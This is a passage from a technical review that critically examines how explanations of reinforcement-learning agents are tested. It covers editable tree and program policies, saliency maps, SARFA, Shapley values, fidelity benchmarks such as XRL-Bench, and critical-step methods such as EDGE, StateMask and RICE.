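Every participant had an explanation on the second attempt, so the study can rank the four forms of explanation but can't separate their benefit from the benefit of practice. The explanation may have been harmful for some participants. One wrote that the program made them "second guess" their first choice, and another called it "functionally useless".

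According to an earlier report of the same experiment, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021), the tree came from a dataset that online workers created by filling in a template with fifteen boxes, enough for seven tests and eight actions. If so, a person wrote the tree, using conditions that the researchers had chosen to be meaningful. People might find a tree learned by an algorithm, with thresholds like 0.81, harder to use.

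### Who edited the programs?

If people understand a policy, they should be able to improve it. Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), which introduces a method for learning programs in the Karel grid world. Three people who had programming experience but didn't know Karel's language edited a program for each of three tasks. They had 30 minutes per program. They first changed up to five statements, then tried again with a limit of three.

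| Task | Original score | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding markers to marked squares | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Placing a marker in each corner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Collecting every marker on the grid | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The paper reports average improvements of 97 per cent with three edits and 125 per cent with five. The corner task dominates both averages because its original score was so low. The average absolute gains were 0.32 and 0.41, which is still a lot for so few edits. The choice of programs was also fair, since each had the median reward of five training runs.

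However, the editing screen showed an animation of the agent, the current program's reward and the best reward so far, so participants could keep trying changes until the reward rose. The three-edit limit also applied only after they had already worked on the same program.

A person may need to understand little of a program to repair it, as one of the edited corner programs shows. The learned program is mostly a long run of right turns, which largely cancel out, followed by an instruction to put down a marker. The editor left the turns alone and wrapped the last few instructions in two loops that walk along each wall, place a marker and turn. The repair is clever, but it depends more on knowing how to solve the task than on knowing what the learned program was doing.

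The experiment shows that programmers can improve these policies by hand, which would be hopeless with a neural network's weights. It doesn't show how much the learned program contributed, which the experimenters could have measured by giving other programmers the same 30 minutes and the same screen but an empty program.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, also describe their policies as editable by people. Their method, INTERPRETER, copies a neural network into a tree and prints it as a Python program. They report three edits:

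- In Seaquest, where the original agent ignored the divers it had collected because the game gives no reward for saving them, one added line sends the submarine up whenever it is carrying a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.
- In Pong, they replaced the opponent's vertical position with the ball's in one of the program's six tests. The agent then played as well as before and no longer got worse when the opponent stood still after returning the ball.
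- In Tennis, they trained separate programs for the two sides of the net and added a test to choose between them. The combination beat a single program of the same total size.

Kohler and colleagues made all of these edits themselves and measured only how the agents played. They knew what to look for because earlier research had described the faults in Seaquest and Pong. The edits show that a small change to the text can repair the policy, but not that an outsider would find the right line to change.

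Outsiders did take part in a separate study, in which 19 machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other methods. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. Trust meant being able to check whether the agent picks the right action for the right reasons. The Pong program used the opponent's position for the wrong reasons, so the researchers could easily have tested this ability directly by asking the practitioners to find that fault and counting how many did.

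One outside agronomist also checked a policy for fertilising maize, which INTERPRETER had copied perfectly from a human expert's rule, and confirmed that the inputs it relies on make agricultural sense. The original rule was a simple schedule of 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser after 39, 45 and 80 days. INTERPRETER's program gives the right amounts, but it does so through tests such as whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5. Subtracting days from nitrogen has no obvious meaning, and most farmers would surely prefer the schedule.

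### From classifying to controlling

The belief that people can read trees predates these experiments. In their 2025 paper on proxy measures, Kohler and colleagues trace it to work by Freitas, Martens, Verbeke and others, published between 2010 and 2014. By their account, user studies found decision trees easier to understand than neural networks, weighted sums and oblique trees, whose tests combine several inputs. INTERPRETER's trees are oblique, since they test differences between inputs. Its developers argue that this does no harm because a difference often represents a distance. That argument is convincing for the positions of the ball and paddle in Pong, but not for the difference between an amount of nitrogen and a number of days.

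The older evidence comes from classification, where a model gives one answer per case. A reader has to follow an agent's policy over many steps, so mistakes can add up. In Slack and colleagues' study, people worked out the correct output for 77 per cent of small trees. If they were equally accurate at each step of an agent's policy, and their mistakes were independent, they would get ten actions in a row right only about 7 per cent of the time.

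Following an agent over several steps also requires knowledge that the tree doesn't contain. A cart-pole tree gives the direction of the next push, but the reader has to work out where that push will leave the cart and pole before using the tree again. In most of the experiments above, the researchers supplied each new state, so participants didn't have to work it out. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants came closest to facing this difficulty, because they had to predict a short sequence of actions.

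### Small policies and technical readers

Most studies with people have used policies smaller than the ones that perform well on harder tasks. The tree in the highway study had at most seven tests, and the Pong program had six. Silva and colleagues trained no tree with more than 32 leaves, and their best results for cart-pole came from much smaller ones. INTERPRETER's programs needed 64 nodes, or about 32 leaves, to match the neural networks consistently on six of eight Atari games. None of these experiments varied policy size to find where readers begin to fail.

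The inputs were usually quantities with a plain meaning, such as the speed of a car, the angle of a pole or whether the square ahead is clear. The exceptions were the Ms. Pac-Man studies, whose inputs had no names. These studies didn't include a version with named inputs, so they can't show how much the missing names matter.

The readers were mostly programmers, machine-learning practitioners or people with training in reinforcement learning. The highway study included a wider public, but its task was one that nearly everyone knows from experience. The closest evidence about people who have to rely on a learned policy at work, such as factory planners or nurses, is one agronomist's opinion of the maize program.

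## Testing saliency maps and feature scores against the agent

Developers explain many neural-network agents by showing which inputs mattered. For an agent that plays from images, the explanation is usually a saliency map. For one that receives a list of numbers, it is a score for each number, or feature. Evaluators can test both kinds of explanation without human readers by changing the inputs and watching the agent, but the results depend heavily on how they change the inputs.

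### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a method that blurs one small part of the screen at a time. The altered frame is

altered frame = (1 − M) × original frame + M × blurred frame

where M is a mask that is largest at the chosen location and fades to 0 within a few pixels. If the location is on the ball in Pong, the network gets less precise information about where the ball is. They run the network on both frames and calculate

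policy saliency = ½ × sum over all actions of (original output − altered output)²

value saliency = ½ × (original V − altered V)²

The outputs are the network's raw scores for the actions, and V is its estimate of the return. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction gives a coarse map, which they enlarge and lay over the screen. They prefer to blur the area rather than cover it with a grey square, because a square adds edges and a colour that were not there.

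Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to explain their agents' strategies. Their Pong agent won over 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. As the agent prepared this shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent exploits the game's predictability by performing a precise series of actions.

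But the calculation shows only that blurring the ball in the current frame hardly changed the network's outputs. The network also has a memory of earlier frames, which the method doesn't blur, so it could have been using that memory to track the ball. Deflecting the ball in mid-flight would help show whether the network was tracking it or following a memorised routine.

### Singling out the chosen action

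The policy saliency adds up the changes for all actions, so an object can light up even if it affects only actions the agent didn't take. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score called SARFA to isolate the chosen action. It starts with the chosen action's share of the exponentiated Q-values:

P = exp(Q of the chosen action) / sum of exp(Q) over all actions

Δp is the fall in P when the object is removed. The method then compares how the remaining actions divide up the rest before and after the removal. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two divisions, which is 0 when they are identical, then

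K = 1 / (1 + D)

saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

Puri and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays a strong bishop move. Removing White's queen makes all of White's moves worse by about the same amount. Removing a knight that protects another bishop ruins the chosen move in particular. Removing a black pawn leaves the chosen move as good as before but improves a different one. Suppose there are only three moves, with Q-values of 2 for the chosen one and 1 for each of the others. With invented numbers for each removal, the scores are:

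| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | Squared changes, halved | Drop in the chosen move's Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 |

The third column follows Greydanus and colleagues' formula, and the fourth follows a 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues. SARFA handles the queen best. But for the pawn, the simple drop in Q-value is 0, as desired, while SARFA scores the pawn almost as high as the knight. The chosen move's share falls because another move has improved, and K, at 0.75, corrects for this only slightly. The correction can be stronger in real positions with dozens of moves.

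Puri and colleagues tested SARFA by having three chess experts mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. Its maps matched the experts' markings better than maps from the two older methods did. SARFA's maps also helped players solve puzzles. Neither result shows that the maps are faithful to the agent, because an agent could choose the same move as the experts for different reasons.

### Shapley values

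Changing one feature at a time can miss features that duplicate each other. If a robot has two identical speedometers, removing either one changes nothing. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by considering every combination of features. For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets C without i of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

where |C| is the number of features in C and v(C) is the quantity to be explained when only the features in C are known. In other words, we reveal the features one by one in a random order, note how much v changes when feature i appears, and average over all orders.

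*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that a feature's Shapley value depends on what the characteristic function v measures. It can measure the probability of an action, the agent's estimate of its return, or the return the agent would actually earn if it acted without the missing features.

In one of their grid worlds, an agent can be on any of four squares, arranged in two columns (x) and two rows (y), and should always go north. The return is 8 from either lower square and 9 from either upper one. Take the agent's estimate on the lower left square:

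- If nothing is known, the expected estimate is (8 + 8 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 8.5. Revealing the row lowers it to 8, a change of −0.5.
- If the column is already known, the expected estimate is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5. Revealing the row again changes it by −0.5.

The row therefore has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the estimate. But its Shapley value for the actual return is 0, because the agent would still go north without knowing its row. Someone who mistook the −0.5 for an effect on performance would wrongly conclude that the agent does better without that information.

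A feature can also affect an agent's action without affecting its return. For example, if two routes through a city are equally short, an agent might turn left when it sees a road sign and right when it doesn't, and get the same return either way. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier work for applying the SHAP software to policies and value estimates without working out what the results mean for an agent.

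A further difficulty is that a policy needs all of its inputs, so someone has to decide what the agent would do without some of them. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) compares two agents at a junction whose sign gives a direction and a distance. Both turn right when they see the whole sign, so watching them read complete signs would not distinguish them. Agent A guesses if the direction is hidden, while agent B needs only the direction or the distance. For the probability of turning right, the direction gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and the distance 0 for agent A, but each gets 0.25 for agent B.

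Their general solution is to average the policy's action probabilities over the states the agent actually visits that match the known features. This avoids impossible combinations of features, which SHAP can create because it treats features as independent. But it would miss the fault in our corridor robot. The lamp was lit in every training run, so it is lit in all the matching states. Hiding the lamp therefore doesn't change the average, and the lamp gets a value of 0 even if the network depends on it.

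Calculating Shapley values exactly also quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, since n features have 2ⁿ combinations. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is one attempt to reduce the computation.

### Removing the top-ranked features

The most direct test of a ranking is to remove the features at the top and see what happens. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual version for agents:

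fidelity = return with all features − return without the k top-ranked features

A larger loss of return counts as higher fidelity. Evaluators also remove the lowest-ranked features, which should make little difference. Instead of the return, they can measure the change in the action or in the network's output. The measure has to match what the explanation is meant to explain. The road sign would fail a test based on return, although it correctly explains why the agent turned left.

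The result also depends on what replaces the missing feature. Suppose the corridor robot with the lamp fault also reads its battery voltage, which is always between 11.5 and 12.5. On square 2, its network calculates

Q(right) − Q(left) = 10 × lamp − 5 + (voltage − 12)

where the lamp is 1 when lit and 0 when dark. With a lit lamp and 12 volts, the difference is 5, so the robot goes right. The table shows how much the difference changes when an evaluator removes each feature.

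| Replacement | Change without the lamp reading | Change without the voltage reading |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 12 |
| A value from the training runs | 0 | At most 0.5 |
| A value that could occur after deployment (a dark lamp or 11.5 volts) | 10 | 0.5 |

Replacing readings with zeros gives a better score to an explanation that ranks the battery first than to one that ranks the lamp first. But the robot could never run at 0 volts, and no real voltage would change its direction. Using values from training avoids the impossible reading but makes the lamp look irrelevant. Only the test in the last row identifies the real fault, and an evaluator who thought to try a dark lamp would have little need for the explanation.

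Unnatural inputs are a general problem. Qian and colleagues note in their work on copied policies that an agent's policy is generally undefined for partial inputs, so simple masking can produce states unlike any the agent has experienced. Work on image classifiers suggests the problem is hard to fix. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that replacement values that remove information well also make images less like the training data, and that filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't solve this. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) removes pixels at random to estimate how much of the effect comes from unnatural images, which gives a baseline that an explanation should clearly beat.

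Even with a good replacement, two reasonable tests can give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes comprehensiveness, the drop in output when the top features are removed, from sufficiency, the drop when only those features are kept. If an explanation names only one of the two identical speedometers, removing that speedometer changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is as bad as possible. Keeping only that speedometer preserves all the information about speed, so sufficiency may be excellent. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where two measures of fidelity rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

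### Putting the pixels back

In an insertion test, the evaluator instead starts with a completely obscured image, uncovers the pixels in order of importance and records the network's output at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a map scores well if the output rises early.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran what they believed was the first computed comparison of this kind for agents. They trained agents on four Atari games and tested five saliency-map methods on 1,000 states from each game. Each step of the test uncovered 84 pixels, about 1.2 per cent of the input.

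They obscured the screen in two ways, with black and with random pixels, and measured two outputs. One was the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value for the complete screen, which mainly reflects how good the situation is. The other was the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the alternatives. These are some of the results for Pac-Man:

| Method | Q-value, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
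|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (slides a black square over the screen) | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE (combines many random masks) | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion and SARFA score best when the test uses black pixels but do worse than a random map when it uses random pixels. These results depend on how the maps are made. When Huber and colleagues used grey squares for occlusion, its Q-value score with random pixels rose from 0.54 to 2.98. When they switched SARFA to blurring, its advantage score rose from −0.74 to 1.12. Both methods then fell to about the level of a random map in the tests with black pixels. A map can therefore score well largely because the method that made it alters the screen in a similar way to the test.

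The score of 3.08 is strange because every Q-value curve ends at 1, when the image is the complete screen. If the areas are averages over the steps, as they appear to be, the network gave partly black screens Q-values about three times as high, on average, as that of the real screen. In that case, the test rewards occlusion for producing screens whose value the network overestimates. *Back to the Baseline* identifies a related bias in image classification, where insertion favours methods that quickly make the obscured image resemble the network's training images again.

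The comparison also probably overstates how well the methods perform, because Huber and colleagues tuned the methods' settings to do well on insertion tests, though this is better than adjusting them until the maps look sensible. Even with this tuning, no method did well on all four versions of the test. SARFA was best for the choice of action, while occlusion and RISE were better for the value of the situation. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the displayed game score, which the other methods regularly did. The game score is a good clue to how the game is going but is little help in deciding where to move next.

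### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by replacing the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and found that some types of map hardly changed.

Huber and colleagues did the same with their Atari agents, starting at the output layer. After each layer, they made a new map and compared it with the original. One of their three similarity measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

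Most methods passed, but Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed relatively little when the output layer was randomised, even though this layer influences the action most directly. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the formula, which adds up changes over all actions. When they kept the blur but measured only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. These results support Puri and colleagues' objection to adding up changes over all actions.

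The similarity measure can also cause a false alarm. The LIME method divides the screen into patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same score. On a measure that compares edges, LIME's maps scored as similar before and after randomisation, probably because the patch borders did not move.

This test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. For example, a procedure that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass, because new weights would produce new dots.

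### Changing the input slightly

Stability tests check whether an explanation changes much when the input changes a little. *XRL-Bench*, the 2024 benchmark, measures relative input stability:

RIS = largest value, over nearby inputs, of (relative change in the feature scores / relative change in the input)

If the input changes by 1 per cent and the scores by 20 per cent, the ratio is 20. Lower is better.

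The formula assumes that similar inputs should have similar explanations. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticises stability tests for counting inputs as similar when they are numerically close or look alike, even though the model may treat them quite differently. In Pong, changing a few pixels can change whether the paddle has to move, and a faithful explanation should then change too.

Relative changes are also hard to interpret for quantities near zero, such as the angle of an upright pole. This may be why the seven methods in *XRL-Bench* score between 14 and 55 on CartPole but between 1.0 and 1.9 on a basketball game with far more inputs. The lower scores don't show that explanations of the basketball agent are more reliable.

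### Seven methods in six games

*XRL-Bench* combines several of these tests. It covers LunarLander, CartPole, Flappy Bird, Breakout, Pong and the commercial basketball game Dunk City Dynasty, which has 520 inputs and 52 actions. It compares seven methods on the four games with numerical inputs. Two are SARFA and the method from Greydanus and colleagues. Three calculate importance from the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes in each input. The other two are TabularLIME, which fits a simple model around each state, and TabularSHAP, which the benchmark's developers created. TabularSHAP trains an ensemble of decision trees to copy the agent, then calculates Shapley values for the trees.

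There are four measures of fidelity:

- **AIM** is the share of states in which the agent keeps its action after the evaluator replaces the most important features with zeros. Lower is better.
- **AUM** is the same share after replacing the least important features. Higher is better.
- **PGI** is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where f is the agent's output and x′ is the input x with a little random noise added to the most important features. Higher is better.
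- **PGU** is the same average with noise added to the least important features. Lower is better.

Each score combines the results for all possible numbers of features. TabularSHAP came first in seven of the eight comparisons of AIM and AUM on numerical games, but it did much less well on the measures that use noise:

| Method | Dunk City, AIM (lower is better) | Dunk City, PGI (higher is better) | CartPole, AIM | CartPole, PGI |
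|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.214 | 0.905 | 0.134 | 0.452 |
| TabularLIME | 0.215 | 0.954 | 0.613 | 0.646 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.323 | 0.808 | 0.260 | 0.654 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.326 | 0.766 | 0.268 | 0.655 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.337 | 0.790 | 0.377 | 0.651 |
| SARFA | 0.361 | 0.952 | 0.602 | 0.503 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 0.364 | 0.951 | 0.556 | 0.411 |

In Dunk City, SARFA and the method from Greydanus and colleagues rank in the last two places on AIM but close behind the top method on PGI. In CartPole, TabularSHAP ranks first on AIM but second to last on PGI. Both measures are supposed to capture fidelity, so a researcher could make several of these methods look good or bad by reporting only one measure.

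The benchmark's developers attribute TabularSHAP's average results on PGI and PGU to the uncertainty that noise introduces, and say that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis. But setting features to zero is also a perturbation, and often a cruder one. In CartPole, zero is a normal value that means the pole is upright or the cart is centred, so setting an upright pole's angle to zero changes nothing, however important the angle is.

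The developers also ranked features both by score and by absolute score, and used whichever ranking gave the better result. The tables include no random ranking for comparison, which would have been useful in at least two games. In Flappy Bird, for six of the seven methods, the agent changed its action less often when it lost the "important" features (measured by AIM) than when it lost the "unimportant" ones (measured by AUM). In Pong, none of the five methods tested on images scored above 0.17 on AUM, meaning that the agent rarely kept its action even when the pixels it lost were supposedly unimportant. A random choice among its six actions would match the original action about as often. The blanked-out screens had probably become so unnatural that how the pixels were ranked made little difference.

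The stability results are mixed too. The developers call DeepSHAP the most stable method, and it came first in LunarLander, Flappy Bird and Pong. But integrated gradients came first in CartPole and Breakout, and TabularSHAP came first in Dunk City.

### Moving the bricks

All of these tests check scores, but people usually go further and use saliency maps to explain what the agent is doing. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers justify such explanations and then tested three of them.

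They searched 90 papers that cited saliency methods for agents, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. In every claim, the highlighted areas were taken to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 claims also explained its behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with a further experiment. Eight of the claims, including the one about the precise series of actions in Pong, were from Greydanus and colleagues' paper, and none of the eight had been tested.

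Some claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. An experimenter can then change the objects and check whether the agent behaves as predicted.

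They did this with Toybox, a set of Atari games that lets the experimenter edit the game itself instead of painting over pixels, so the edited screens are ones the game could draw. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and made saliency maps with three methods.

In Breakout, players can score quickly by knocking a tunnel through the bricks and bouncing the ball around behind them. The tunnel is often bright on saliency maps, so researchers had inferred that agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole wall sideways and, in other tests, mirroring it either alone or together with the ball and paddle. The tunnel's brightness changed with its position, whereas it should have stayed about the same if the agent recognised tunnels in general.

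This is good evidence against a general ability to aim at tunnels, but it doesn't show that the original map was wrong. The agent may have been sensitive to a tunnel in one place and not in another, in which case the maps were faithful but the claim that it aims at tunnels was too general. The experiment also tested that claim only indirectly, because it measured how bright the tunnel was in the saliency maps rather than where the agent hit the ball.

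In saliency maps for an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, possibly because the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times for up to 1,000 steps.

All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, while the score's brightness on the saliency map stayed close to its normal pattern. The map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered, which is surprising and useful to know, but it did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would reduce the reward most.

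Atrey and colleagues also correlated the changes in reward with the changes in saliency. For maps that mask whole objects, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The main text describes all but one of them as statistically insignificant, but according to the table in the appendix, only the correlation for the frozen score is insignificant. Their conclusion still holds, because even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation.

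In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, enemies near the player seemed brighter, which suggested that the agent watched for close enemies to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, maps made by masking objects showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method showed a weak one, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies, this relationship almost disappeared, and only one enemy still showed a significant correlation, of −0.13. Watching more episodes would not have revealed this, because the relationship was present in ordinary play.

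Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but not for explaining it. Their experiments cover only two agents, but a Pong example from Delfosse and colleagues is consistent with this conclusion. Importance maps of standard neural-network agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like the right things to attend to. Yet the agents did much worse when the opponent was invisible but still playing. The maps correctly included the opponent's paddle, but gave viewers no reason to suspect that the agents relied on it so heavily. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still use saliency maps for agents mainly as an exploratory tool.

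### From sensitivity to reasons

A good fidelity score supports a statement such as "replacing these features with zeros changes this agent's action more than replacing other features does". It doesn't support "the agent went up because it was chasing the ball", since many different strategies can make an agent sensitive to the ball. Beechey and colleagues make a similar point about Shapley values, which can establish how much a feature contributed. Any explanation of why it contributed that much is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

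*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that automates tests of this type. The researchers trained three agents with different priorities in Crafter, an open-world game. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Language models then explained the agents' decisions, using tools that included SHAP. For each explanation, another language model wrote five predictions of what the agent would do if the state were edited in a particular way. The researchers made the edits, ran the agent and counted the correct predictions.

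Across 41 scenarios, a dashboard of standard explanation tools scored 0.20. A language model without a structured procedure scored 0.14, although its explanations got 0.99 for fluency. Kim and colleagues' own system, which breaks a draft explanation into claims and checks them on the agent before presenting them, scored 0.46. If the draft explanation is that the agent made a pickaxe because it planned to gather iron, for example, the system can remove the iron from the state and see whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running the agent gave only 0.18, so the improvement came from the checks.

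The system has an advantage in this benchmark because it checks its claims with the same kind of edits that the benchmark uses to score them. Explanations that make simple claims may also be scored on easier predictions. Even with the checks, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

Researchers can also test explanation methods on a system whose workings they already know. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console in software that gradient-based methods can analyse. The rebuilt console's memory and screens exactly match those of an established Atari emulator on all 64 supported games. Researchers can now check whether a gradient-based method finds the part of the console's memory that controls an object on the screen. This is a demanding test of the method, but the known mechanism belongs to the console, and a trained agent may work differently.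 Greydanus and colleagues came closer to a known answer for an agent by adding pixels to the screen that revealed an expert's next move and training agents to rely on them.

None of these computed tests involves anyone reading the explanations, so even a perfect score for ranking Dunk City's 520 inputs would not be evidence that people understand the agent better.

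## Testing explanations by key moments, altered states and separate rewards

Saliency maps and feature scores explain one action at a time. Someone reviewing a game the agent lost may want to know at what point it lost, what would have made it act differently, or which reward it was pursuing. Researchers have built explanations that answer each of these questions, and each kind of explanation needs its own test.

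### Finding the decisive steps

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, look for the time steps that decided an episode's result. They record tens of thousands of episodes and train a second model to predict the result from the states and actions, so they don't need access to the agent's network. The model reduces each time step to one number, f. When the result is a number, the prediction is

predicted result = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

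where T is the length of the episode. Steps with large weights w count as important. In games that end in a win or a loss, each outcome has its own set of weights.

In the main version of EDGE, these weights are the same for every episode. If step 150 has a large weight, it counts as important in every episode, whatever happens at that moment. Guo and colleagues can adapt the ranking to a single episode by adding steps that correlate with the top-ranked ones, but they used the fixed weights in their main test of fidelity. EDGE also got a perfect stability score in all three games in the paper's supplement, because disturbing an episode can't change a ranking that doesn't depend on it.

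The model predicted at least 99 per cent of results correctly, but steps that help to predict a result don't necessarily cause it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlights the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. Those steps help to predict the result, but the agent may have lost the point earlier by moving to the wrong place.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, interfere with the agent instead. They train a second network, called a mask, that can replace the agent's action with a random one at any step. Training minimises

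|return with the mask − return without it|

while pushing the mask to replace actions, since it could otherwise get a perfect result by never replacing any. Steps where the mask leaves the agent alone count as important. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball flies towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle. Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals by 5.2 per cent on average and 15.0 per cent at most. This is good evidence that the steps the mask overrides hardly matter, even when it overrides many in the same game.

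*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the training by having the mask maximise the agent's return plus a small bonus for each random action, which cuts training time by 16.8 per cent on average. The method assumes that random actions are never better on average than the agent's own, so it may suit weak agents less well. The StateMask study had already found that simply maximising the masked agent's return gave lower fidelity for poorly trained agents.

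In one of the RICE examples, a car crashes after crossing two lanes. The mask marks the lane change as the most important step, which is much more useful to an engineer than marking the collision. But an important step need not contain a mistake, because, as the RICE paper notes, an agent may already take the best action in a critical state.

### Randomising the important steps

To score an explanation, Guo and colleagues take the top-ranked steps, such as the top 10 per cent, and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the episode up to the start of this run, make the agent act randomly until the run ends, and then let it finish the game normally. In the version that Cheng and colleagues use, where higher is better, the score is

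fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

Here d is the change in the final reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the episode. The original EDGE score has the opposite sign, so a lower EDGE score is better.

Suppose episodes last 200 steps and the largest possible change is 1. With invented results and natural logarithms, four explanations would score as follows:

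| Steps randomised | Average change in reward | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps chosen by method A | 0.30 | log(0.30 / 0.05) = 1.79 |
| 40 steps chosen by method B | 0.60 | log(0.60 / 0.20) = 1.10 |
| 1 step chosen by method C | 0.05 | log(0.05 / 0.005) = 2.30 |
| 10 consecutive steps chosen at random | 0.05 | log(0.05 / 0.05) = 0 |

The score measures the effect per step, so method C gets the best score although its step rarely changes the result. A method that scatters its choices can benefit from this, because its longest run will be short. The RICE paper avoids the problem by using a window of fixed width. It also averages the change in reward before taking the logarithm. Otherwise, in games with only two results, a single game whose result didn't change would score minus infinity.

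The test can also miss important steps. If a goalkeeper has two chances to stop a ball, randomising the action at only one of them may not change the outcome. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that examining several separate runs would improve the test.

StateMask had the highest fidelity in all ten games, ahead of EDGE and two methods based on the agent's value estimates. However, the StateMask network learns from the effects of random actions, and the test also uses random actions. This gives it an advantage over EDGE, which learns only from recordings, just as saliency maps have an advantage when they alter the screen in the same way as the test.

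Cheng and colleagues also randomised a fixed share of steps during 500 new games. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points.

| Game and share of steps | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 10% | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| Pong, 30% | −71.1 | −70.1 | −62.6 | −86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 10% | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 30% | −11.7 | −61.9 | −61.9 | −61.9 |

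In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated robot has to run past a blocker. StateMask clearly does best when 10 per cent of actions are randomised, but three methods tie at 30 per cent, probably because so many random actions ruin the run whenever they occur. The result for EDGE is also puzzling, because Guo and colleagues had reported a fall of 35.1 points in the same game after randomising 30 steps. The set-up therefore seems to matter a great deal.

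Neither table nor ranking shows how much damage the same number of randomly chosen steps would do. The RICE paper does include random steps, and both versions of the mask scored higher on fidelity in all eight of its tasks. It also tests whether the chosen steps are good starting points for further training:

| Task | Before | After training from random steps | After training from the mask's steps |
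|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Autonomous driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Defending a computer network | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |

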